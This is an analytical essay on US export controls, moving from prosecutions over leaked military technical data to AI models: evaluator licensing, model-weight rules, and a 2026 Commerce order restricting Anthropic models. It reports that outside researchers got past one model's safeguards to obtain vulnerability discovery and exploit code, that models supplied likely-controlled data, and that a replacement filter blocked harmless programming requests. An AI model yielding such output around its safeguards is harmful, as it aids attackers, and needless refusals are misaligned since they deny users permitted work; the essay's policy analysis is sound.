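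Roth let a Chinese graduate student see the project's weekly reports and use the Force Stand, a device that measured the actuators' force. An Iranian student also had access to it. In May 2006 Roth travelled to China with a printed copy of one report, a flash drive holding others, and a laptop containing a proposal for a second military project. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but Roth had the Chinese student email a paper containing project data to a Chinese professor's account.

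Roth argued that the work was not yet connected to anything on the Munitions List. The next aircraft to carry the actuators would have been commercial, and Roth had left the project before anyone fitted them to any aircraft. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit disagreed. Judge Martin explained in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011) that technical data includes information required for design and development, so the controls apply at every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone.

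The court could easily identify that goal because the Air Force was paying for the work. The contract also removed the doubt about peaceful uses that had mattered in Edler. A laboratory that studied the same airflow effects without a military customer would have a much better argument than Roth did.

A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison. Prosecutors did not have to show that the data had helped anyone. One conviction was for the proposal on the laptop, which gave no uplift if nobody opened it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, a senior official called the illegal export of restricted military data in general "a serious threat to national security", but the announcement did not assess the value of these particular reports. A set of training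 slides, *Export Control Roth Case*, describes practical use of the underlying theory as "technically complex", so a recipient would still have had a lot to do.

### Night-vision parts

In 2007, ITT Corporation, which made night-vision goggles for the US military, became the first major defense contractor convicted of a crime under the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR. Much of the case concerned a specially coated glass lens that protects the goggles from laser weapons. Parts of this filter's written specification were secret.

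An ITT manager who needed a new supplier sent drawings of the filter to a company in Singapore without a licence. The manager also had a colleague post the secret specification to a British company that had no clearance to receive it. ITT applied for a licence to send one of the drawings to Britain only after this. The State Department, unaware that the British company already had the drawing and the specification, refused, explaining that the drawing was "of no value without specifications", which were secret. The officials judged the drawing by what else was needed to make it useful, and they saw little reason for anyone to want it alone.

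The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* records what several recipients went on to make.

| What ITT sent | Who used it | What they made |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings of the filter | A Chinese optics company, working from a drawing derived from them in Singapore | As many as 20,000 uncoated lenses |
| A drawing and the secret specification | A British company | At least 1,000 coated filters |
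| Drawings of a switch for a newer goggle | A Japanese company and its Chinese sister company | Hundreds of switches |

The drawings were evidently useful without the specification, at least to a company that already knew how to make lenses. This case is better evidence about partial help than most, because the recipients produced the parts. But they were experienced manufacturers filling orders for ITT, and nobody tested what they could have made without its drawings.

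ITT also shared the optical design of the newer goggle with the Singapore company. An ITT engineer had written in an email that anyone who knew the "optical train", the arrangement of lenses and other optical parts, could "determine how the whole system works". Prosecutors cited the email as evidence of harm. It deserves more weight than a press statement because the engineer was discussing how to protect the design and had no reason to exaggerate for a court. However, the email is about understanding the goggle, which is easier than building one.

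Shortly before its guilty plea, ITT said it was certain that the "heart of this technology", the night-vision tube, was secure, and that there was no evidence that know-how for making the tubes had reached China (Epstein, 2007, *ITT Nears Justice Settlement*). But U.S. Attorney John Brownlee said the company had "threatened to turn on the lights on the modern battlefield" for America's enemies (Brownlee, 2007, *Statement of U.S. Attorney John Brownlee on the Guilty Plea of ITT*).

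The two statements are compatible. A foreign army might be unable to make the goggles without the tube, but investigators also worried that an adversary could learn how to make American goggles less effective in combat. Information about one part could be enough for that. ITT's defence addressed only whether the information would help someone make the goggles.

John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, an outside analyst, made the most careful public comment on who would benefit. He thought the goggles would be almost no help to al Qaeda, but he would have worried if Iraqi insurgents had obtained thousands of them or if China could copy them.

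ITT pleaded guilty to exporting the filter data without a licence and to leaving important facts out of reports to the State Department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ITT Corporation to Pay $100 Million Penalty and Plead Guilty* (2007) breaks the $100 million into a $2 million fine, $28 million in forfeited proceeds, $20 million for the State Department, and a $50 million penalty that ITT could offset by investing in better night-vision technology. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge about the newer goggle, so no trial tested the claim about its optical design.

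### Honeywell's drawings of individual parts

Between 2011 and 2015, the American manufacturer Honeywell used a file-sharing platform to send foreign recipients drawings of parts for military aircraft, engines, a tank and a missile. The drawings showed layouts, dimensions and shapes for castings and finished parts. Honeywell identified 71 controlled drawings that it had sent without permission, and in 2018 it disclosed a second set. In 2021 it settled 34 charges for $13 million, with $5 million suspended for spending on compliance, according to Defense News' *Honeywell fined $13 million for defense export violations* (2021).

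Honeywell's drawings were technical data because they contained information required to manufacture defense articles, as the law firm GW Thompson Law explains. Honeywell said the technology was commercially available throughout the world and that "no detailed manufacturing or engineering expertise was shared", but neither point rebuts the charge. The definition of technical data does not require the sender to also teach the recipient how to do the work.

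Honeywell's point about expertise is much more relevant to harm. A drawing gives the dimensions of a turbine part but may not explain how to cast it without defects. An experienced foundry might need only the dimensions, while a beginner would get little from them. Whether Honeywell's statement is reassuring therefore depends on who received the drawings, and its staff normally sent drawings of this kind to suppliers.

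US officials reviewed copies of the drawings and found that sending China drawings of certain engine parts for the F-35, F-22 and B-1B aircraft had harmed national security. They reached the same conclusion about drawings of parts of a helicopter engine in the second set. China also received drawings related to the M1A1 tank and the Tomahawk missile, but the published findings of harm do not include them. Officials did not find that the transfers to Canada, Mexico, Ireland and Taiwan had any direct effect on national security, according to TWZ's *Honeywell Fined Millions Over Exporting Sensitive Info On F-22, F-35, And More*.

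This is about as close as an enforcement case comes to grading each piece of help. But the officials announced only that certain drawings had done harm. They did not say how much, or what a recipient could now make that it could not before. Honeywell's account was no better as evidence. Its first statement to TWZ said officials had assessed the technology as having "no impact on national security". The company then called this an error and sent a new version saying "an impact".

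### Smaller fragments in recent settlements

Some recent cases involve pieces that are even further from a weapon. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$3 million penalty remedial actions required for export violations* describes a US company that gave foreign employees access to wax patterns and the tools for making them. Manufacturers use up these patterns when casting gas turbine engine blades, so no wax ends up in the engine. The company disclosed all 24 violations itself, and the State Department agreed to suspend $1 million of the penalty.

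In 2019, a company called Vizocom sent written specifications to China for an item on BIS's list of military electronics. Sending them required a licence that Vizocom had not sought. BIS issued an order against the company. These facts were enough for a violation, and BIS did not need to find that anyone in China had built the item.

In August 2026 the US subsidiary of the British arms company BAE Systems agreed to pay $36 million, half of it suspended, over charges that included 38 unauthorised exports of technical data to China. Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems' US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026) reports that the State Department let the company keep its export privileges because it had disclosed violations, cooperated and improved its compliance. These reasons all concern the company's conduct, so a company could meet them even after a very damaging leak.

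### Strict liability and willfulness

The agencies can usually impose civil penalties under strict liability, so an exporter can be penalized even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules. Some rules, such as the catch-all controls, are exceptions because they include knowledge as part of the violation. A criminal conviction requires the prosecution to prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt.

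In April 2026 a manufacturer with no formal compliance programme settled with BIS over about $400,000 worth of brushes it had sold to two restricted Chinese companies. The company said it had not known it needed a licence, and it stopped the sales when BIS told it. BIS still imposed a $1.7 million penalty, though KPMG (2026) reports that BIS suspended all of it and will waive it if the company commits no more violations for a year.

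Misreading the rules is no defence to a civil charge either. In another 2026 case, a company used a test from customs law to decide whether its products were still American. BIS replied that the test is not in the EAR, and the company paid $252 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 million penalty highlights consequences of misunderstanding regulations*.

The gap between the two standards is clearest in the case of Bosch, a German engineering company. Its compliance staff wrongly concluded that the rule on foreign products made with American technology covered only physical goods and so did not apply to automotive firmware. Employees elsewhere in the group dismissed warnings or failed to follow up on them. In June 2026 the Department of Justice declined to prosecute, but Bosch paid BIS a civil penalty of about $36.2 million. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security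 Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that this was half the revenue generated. Because the penalty was based on revenue, it does not measure the harm done.

In *Government's Trial Brief*, filed in the Roth case, prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie list three elements required for a criminal conviction under the Arms Export Control Act, and harm is not among them. The defendant must have exported something covered by the Munitions List, had no licence, and acted willfully.

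Courts have disagreed about whether a willful violation requires knowing that the items are on the Munitions List. An Eighth Circuit decision appeared to require this knowledge, and Roth later wanted the jury to acquit unless the government proved it. The Sixth Circuit held that knowing the conduct was unlawful was enough, and there was plenty of evidence that Roth knew. Roth had signed a subcontract acknowledging the export controls, and a university official had warned Roth to take nothing from the project's second phase to China.

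The Sixth Circuit reasoned that export crimes differ from honest mistakes about complicated tax laws because only "educated parties with atypical access" to military technology can commit them. That description fit Roth, but it is harder to apply to someone who buys a $700 riflescope from a shop.

### Who decides that an item is controlled

In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 American riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The Munitions List covered "riflescopes manufactured to military specifications" but did not name any models. At trial a government witness testified that DDTC had concluded this model qualified, but would not say which specifications it met or why. The judge told jurors to treat the question as settled. They convicted Pulungan, who received 48 months in prison.

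Export Law Blog quotes a magistrate judge who asked before the trial where an exporter might find the decision about this riflescope. The trial judge, Crabb (2008), considered the reasons for the listing irrelevant, just as the reasons for banning cocaine are irrelevant in a drug trial. Easterbrook (2009), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *USA v. Doli Pulungan*, used the cocaine comparison to make the opposite point, that prosecutors still have to prove the substance is cocaine and not sugar.

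The appeals court's reading fits the statute better. Congress barred courts from reviewing designations made "in regulations", and the regulation contained only the general description. DDTC had told the manufacturer in 2003 that the model was covered, but the public did not know this until the trial. Easterbrook compared the decision to a designation that an unnamed official had "put in a desk drawer" for use in a prosecution. He suggested that DDTC add the models it had tested to the regulation.

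But the court reversed the conviction on a narrower ground. Pulungan had lied to business associates and planned to ship the riflescopes through Saudi Arabia, but he had done so to evade an arms embargo on Indonesia that no longer existed. This proved that he intended to break a rule, but not that he knew the riflescopes needed a licence. The government had conceded that it had to prove he knew this, so the decision conflicts less directly with Roth than it first appears.

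In United States v. Wu (2013), the First Circuit overturned two convictions for exporting phase shifters, a type of electronic component, to China. It held that the jury should have decided whether the Munitions List covered the parts. The trial judge had instead told jurors to accept the State Department's determination, made after the exports, that it did. The First Circuit upheld most of the other convictions and rejected the argument that the list was too vague to enforce. In Chi Mak, the Ninth Circuit had been more willing to let a judge settle such a question.

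In Roth's case, DDTC also certified for the prosecution that the reports and the Force Stand were defense articles. Roth had less reason to complain than Pulungan, because the contract and the university's warnings had made the material's status clear in advance. Even so, a commenter on Burns's (2011) post about the ruling thought exporters were more at risk than ever of being "second guessed after the fact by the government".

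A company that settles gives up the protection of a jury. A manufacturer that doubts whether its drawing is controlled can refuse to settle and make the government prove that it is, but it then risks a larger penalty and the loss of its export privileges. Most companies settle, so many disputed classifications are never tested in public.

### What the record leaves out

The published record is small. Torres Trade Law's *ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* counted 64 DDTC enforcement actions since 1978, or fewer than two a year. Many began with a company reporting itself. For example, Boeing settled for $51 million in February 2024 over charges that the U.S. State Department based on 24 voluntary disclosures. The record therefore probably overrepresents careful companies with large compliance departments, and it leaves out people who hide their exports well.

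The public also hears about a case late and from parties who have agreed on what to publish. Boeing's charging letter stayed confidential until the settlement, as Clifford Chance's *Sky-High Penalty* (2024) explains. After ITT's plea, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that outsiders might never fully understand the case.

A settlement can be wrong about basic facts. In 2004 ITT paid $8 million in a civil settlement over other violations, including its failure to recover goggles it had lent to foreign customers. The State Department agreed in writing that ITT had voluntarily disclosed everything. Criminal investigators later found that ITT had told the department it had only "recently discovered" the problem, although at least 27 managers and employees had received a list of the overdue equipment two years earlier. If the investigation had ended in 2004, researchers would have had an official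 document describing full cooperation.

Licensing decisions would be a far larger source of data, because officials judge fragments every day when they make them, but the agencies keep most of these decisions confidential. The State Department's comment on ITT's drawing became public only because of the prosecution. DDTC's rulings on which items it controlled were also hard to find at the time of Pulungan's trial. *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly* (Crowell & Moring, 2009) discusses this problem.

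The biggest gap in the published cases is harmless transfers. Suppose exporters make 1,000 unlicensed transfers of drawings, 50 of which do real harm, and officials publish cases on 40 of the harmful ones and 20 of the others. Two-thirds of the published cases would then involve harm, although only 5% of the transfers did. An evaluator who used those cases to estimate how often a drawing helps someone do harm would overestimate the rate by a factor of more than 13.

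The size of penalties is a poor measure of harm. BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, which it called a "major ramp-up in enforcement". The harm from illegal exports surely did not grow 20-fold in a year. Loral and Hughes remain the best cases for studying harm because several agencies' conflicting assessments became public, which almost never happens.

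### Graders and thresholds in evaluations

Evaluators have some advantages over the officials who reviewed Honeywell's drawings. In 2024, OpenAI's graders marked answers without knowing which participants had used the model. Hong and colleagues chose their main outcome in advance and published the result even though the models had not helped more people complete the core tasks. An enforcement agency has little reason to announce that a transfer it investigated made no difference.

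The officials did have a real transfer to a real recipient to examine, which graders lack. Investigators in the ITT case could count the lenses, but a grader marking a written plan has to imagine the person who would carry it out.

A threshold set in advance protects people only if it is specific. A jury would have little to dispute under BIS's 400 MHz example, but in Pulungan's case, whether the riflescope was "manufactured to military specifications" depended on an unpublished decision. Developers' thresholds are often closer to the riflescope entry. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to say what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over its threshold for novel weapons, much as the magistrate asked where an exporter could have found the rule.

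Changing a criterion late is not always a serious fault. Hong and colleagues lowered their standard for virus production before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either result. By contrast, the officials who assessed Honeywell's drawings already knew which ones had gone to China.

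## What happened when export rules met AI models and their evaluators

Honeywell and ITT sent their drawings to foreign recipients themselves, whereas a foreign user can ask an AI model for technical information. The Law Reform Institute tested whether models would supply ITAR-controlled information, with help from an expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether items fell under those rules. As Khawam and Schnabel report in Just Security, the institute asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of the Munitions List, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. In at least one category, every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data.

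The institute called this a proof of concept. A model that succeeded in one category and failed in the rest would get the same result as one that succeeded in all of them. The institute sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide to evading the ITAR. However, this means outsiders can't tell whether the categories were easy. The result also depends on expert judgement, and Pulungan's case showed that even DDTC's own view of an item may not be decisive in court.

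Nobody built anything from the answers, so some may have contained undetected errors. Officials rarely have this problem with a manufacturer's drawings, because the manufacturer has usually made the part. The ITAR definition covers information required to make a defense article, and it is unclear whether a plausible but wrong dimension would qualify.

The test did not measure uplift. The institute reported no comparison group, so the answers might have saved an engineer months of work or added nothing the engineer didn't already know. But a determined user could probably get more help than the test's plain questions did.

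### Who the exporter is

If a user in China gets controlled data from an American model, someone has to be responsible for the export. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item out of the country. The ITAR do not explicitly define "exporter" but use the word in much the same sense.

Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The foreign user is the recipient, so the user cannot also be the exporter. The company decides whether to screen users, restrict access or install filters, and nobody else is better placed to prevent the export. Because civil liability is usually strict, a company might be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

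This is a good argument about who should be responsible, but it is less clear that the definition fits. Boeing knows what it is sending when it ships a part. A developer controls the service as a whole but does not choose each answer, and its staff may never see most of them. Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge that this control is imperfect but think it is enough.

The argument covers only closed models whose developer also runs the service. Anthropic also sells access to its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in those cases two companies could each restrict the user. Models that anyone can download raise different problems, because the developer has no control over later use. If an American asks the model a question and emails the reply to a foreign supplier, the American is the exporter, as with any other email.

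Even a developer that accepted responsibility would struggle to follow the rules. Classifying a piece of information can take an expert hours, and the licence requirement also depends on the user. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Khawam and Schnabel therefore think regulators cannot realistically demand zero failures and should set the strictest expectations for the most sensitive technologies.

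### Foreign experts in safety testing

Export rules can also apply when developers test whether a model is dangerous. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and a deemed export can happen within one office. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian at an AI company who writes prompts to test whether a model will explain how to make ricin, which could involve information controlled under the EAR. In another example, an American evaluator gives a British colleague test protocols about weaponised anthrax, which could involve the ITAR.

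One round of testing might therefore need several authorisations from two agencies. Even one can take longer to get than the few weeks developers often allow for an evaluation. Bloomfield and colleagues think companies must then choose between delaying the release, using only American testers, and risking a violation. Using only American testers is feasible for some studies, such as OpenAI's 2024 trial, but harder when few people in the world have the right expertise.

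The EAR and the ITAR can treat the same tester differently. A British expert might need no licence under the EAR, which has easier terms for Australia Group countries, but the ITAR exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

The WMDP team avoided part of this problem by removing export-controlled material before publishing its questions. A developer testing whether a model will produce such material cannot do the same, because the test is meant to elicit it.

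In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls. It asked the government for general authorisations so that companies could test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrower changes. They want BIS and DDTC to explain which authorisations evaluators can use and to guarantee response times for evaluation requests. They also want each set of rules to include a "safe harbour" that would let approved organisations test with foreign specialists without a separate licence for each case. The agencies could limit it to people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, biosecurity protocols, records that the government can inspect, and periodic audits.

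These conditions matter because evaluators may have to share some of the most dangerous material a model can produce. The size of the problem is uncertain, though, because Bloomfield and colleagues do not name an evaluation that a licence application delayed, and companies have an obvious interest in lighter rules. Bloomfield and colleagues also see some value in the present rules. If a public model's answers can be exports, its developer has a strong reason to find out what it will answer. A safe harbour that covered testing but not release would preserve that incentive.

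The same restrictions can apply to a company's own staff, because models in development may have fewer safeguards than public versions. Khawam and Schnabel recommend technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. Under such a plan, an AI company would log how employees use its internal models, screen staff, and limit access to sensitive systems.

Neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have publicly answered OpenAI's request or adopted the proposed safe harbours.

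### The control on model weights

The first US export control written for AI models covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, as part of a much larger rule about chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor. The control did not cover the answers that a foreign customer gets from an ordinary online service.

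Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that on 13 May 2025 BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The rule's main requirements were due to take effect two days later.

The formal removal took another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, rescinded the old rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS deleted the list entry for model weights. In the new rule, BIS stated that it had never enforced the old one, so it never tested the model-weight control on a real transfer.

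The government kept its underlying powers after dropping the rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, points out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the EAR remained in force. The Commerce Department used both against Anthropic before BIS formally deleted the entry for model weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing. A week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

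Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on Friday 12 June that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and also covered the company's own foreign employees.

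The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. The order also threatened outside evaluation. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and on its face the order required Anthropic to get a licence before AISI's foreign staff could use the model again.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. For a few days, therefore, selected users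 could have Mythos 5 while the public could not have Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. This makes sense if the government had more confidence in those users than in the safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick's letter, seen by Reuters, recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists a third commitment, to detect and deal with security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

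Anthropic had also changed its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the technique behind the government's concern in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Why Commerce acted

A US official confirmed that Lutnick sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters reported, in a story carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details of the concern.

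Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company considered this routine defensive work that revealed nothing unique to Mythos 5.

Administration officials gave a more alarming account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously enough, but a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Outsiders would struggle to settle this disagreement about the company's attitude, but it matters less than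 the disagreement about what the researchers had obtained, which an evaluator could settle by examining the outputs.

Reports also said that a China-linked group might have gained access to Mythos, or might gain it later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* warns that reports of this motive for the controls rely on anonymous sources. Anthropic said the government had never raised it.

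Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official account at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

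According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This does not contradict Kessler, because even a small chance of failure could be unacceptable if the model were dangerous enough. But the published accounts do not include the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reasoning.

### Whether access to a model is an export

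Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence because of a risk that military intelligence users will get an item. The notice was an "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received about its chips in 2022.

Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the order went beyond earlier practice in several ways. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some members doubted it already had that power. Although the military intelligence rule concerns specified countries, Lutnick used it to restrict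 foreign nationals everywhere.

Khawam and Schnabel's argument about model outputs does not depend on settling this question. In their view, an export happens when an answer carries controlled information to a foreign person, so a poem would never need a licence. Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before a foreign customer could use Fable 5, even to write a poem. The order was simpler to apply, but it restricted a great deal of harmless use.

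The letter also did not identify which item made the model controlled "technology". BIS could single out D and E in its 400 MHz example because it had named a product, but a general model might contain information about thousands of products. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower interpretation, that BIS was concerned with the model's offensive outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

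Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the court may have little reason to decide the question. A Dutch appeals court similarly avoided ruling on the central issue in Fouchier's case after the government had granted the licence.

In its November 2026 rule, BIS instead addressed remote access by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The requirement applies mainly to the export or transfer of the chips, so BIS did not have to treat every remote session as an export.

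### Added capability or any sensitive capability

The order left open what makes a model dangerous enough to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. In an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do materially more than what is available elsewhere already allows. In a capability-based approach, they control a model because it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too.

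Anthropic argued that Fable 5 posed little incremental risk. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the report's single exploit demonstration. If these results are right, blocking Fable 5 denied attackers very little of the capability shown in the report.

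The comparison is useful evidence, and more specific than anything the government published. But Anthropic ran it and had a great deal to gain from the result. It also tested only the outputs in the report. If the same technique could have worked on harder tasks, the other models' success on the easy ones would be irrelevant. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and that nobody had found a way to bypass the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks.

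The case for the incremental approach is that controls deprive American companies and their allies of a useful tool, while an adversary switches to another model. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and national security, wondered how the administration would deal with Chinese models that had equally dangerous abilities and fewer safeguards.

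The case for controlling any sensitive capability is that a government cannot take it back once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may get the proof too late. Hoefer takes this argument seriously. He also notes that capability-based control is much easier to administer, because officials can examine one model without knowing what every other model can do. He worries that agencies will drift toward it for that reason, whether or not it is the better policy.

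BIS already uses a capability-based approach for most listed goods. In its 400 MHz example, the product is controlled because of its speed, and an exporter cannot avoid the control by showing that an equally fast foreign product exists. BIS considers foreign availability later, in a separate procedure. Applied to AI models, the same approach would reach much further, because a 400 MHz threshold covers a defined set of products, while almost every advanced model has some ability that an official could call sensitive.

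The choice of baseline can blur Hoefer's distinction between incremental and capability-based tests. Officials could avoid the "boiling frog" problem by fixing the baseline at an earlier date, as OpenAI does. But as models improve, nearly all of them will exceed that baseline, and the incremental test will work much like a capability-based one.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The first criterion, "capability gain", measures how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A bypass could score low on this criterion because last year's models were already dangerous. California's SB 53 prevents that result by leaving other foundation models out of its comparison. The scale's other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes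 to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

### The missing link between tests and licences

Four members of Congress, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick for the standard behind the order on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether the worrying ability was unique to these models, and whether Commerce had tested all models, including those anyone can download, against the same standard.

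Kessler's testimony answered few of these questions. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need the State, Defense and Energy department review that licence applications receive. But the members had asked about a separate process that the Export Control Reform Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler expected more rules on model releases and described the June executive order as the current framework.

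That order could eventually supply part of a standard, because it calls for benchmarks to identify the models it covers. HSF Kramer reported in late June that the government had not published the procedures, standards or definitions. Even a published benchmark would only determine which models the voluntary scheme covers, unless the government also said which results would lead to a licence requirement. Hoefer had made a similar point about CAISI, which already evaluates models under agreements with the major developers but has no published rule connecting its findings to restrictions.

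The scheme is also less voluntary than it sounds. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if developers do not follow the executive order's process. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. There was no export order, and so no legal threshold to examine. Lutnick's explanation for lifting the controls on Anthropic was also imprecise. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote on X about making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

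Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place a model control in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List once it has identified the technical features of concern. Developers would know in advance what might require a licence. BIS would have to state those features precisely enough for developers to test for them, which neither Lutnick nor Kessler had done.

One of the November rule's new controls applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides the specified foreign companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chips' computing power. None of the new controls depends on how a model performed in an evaluation.
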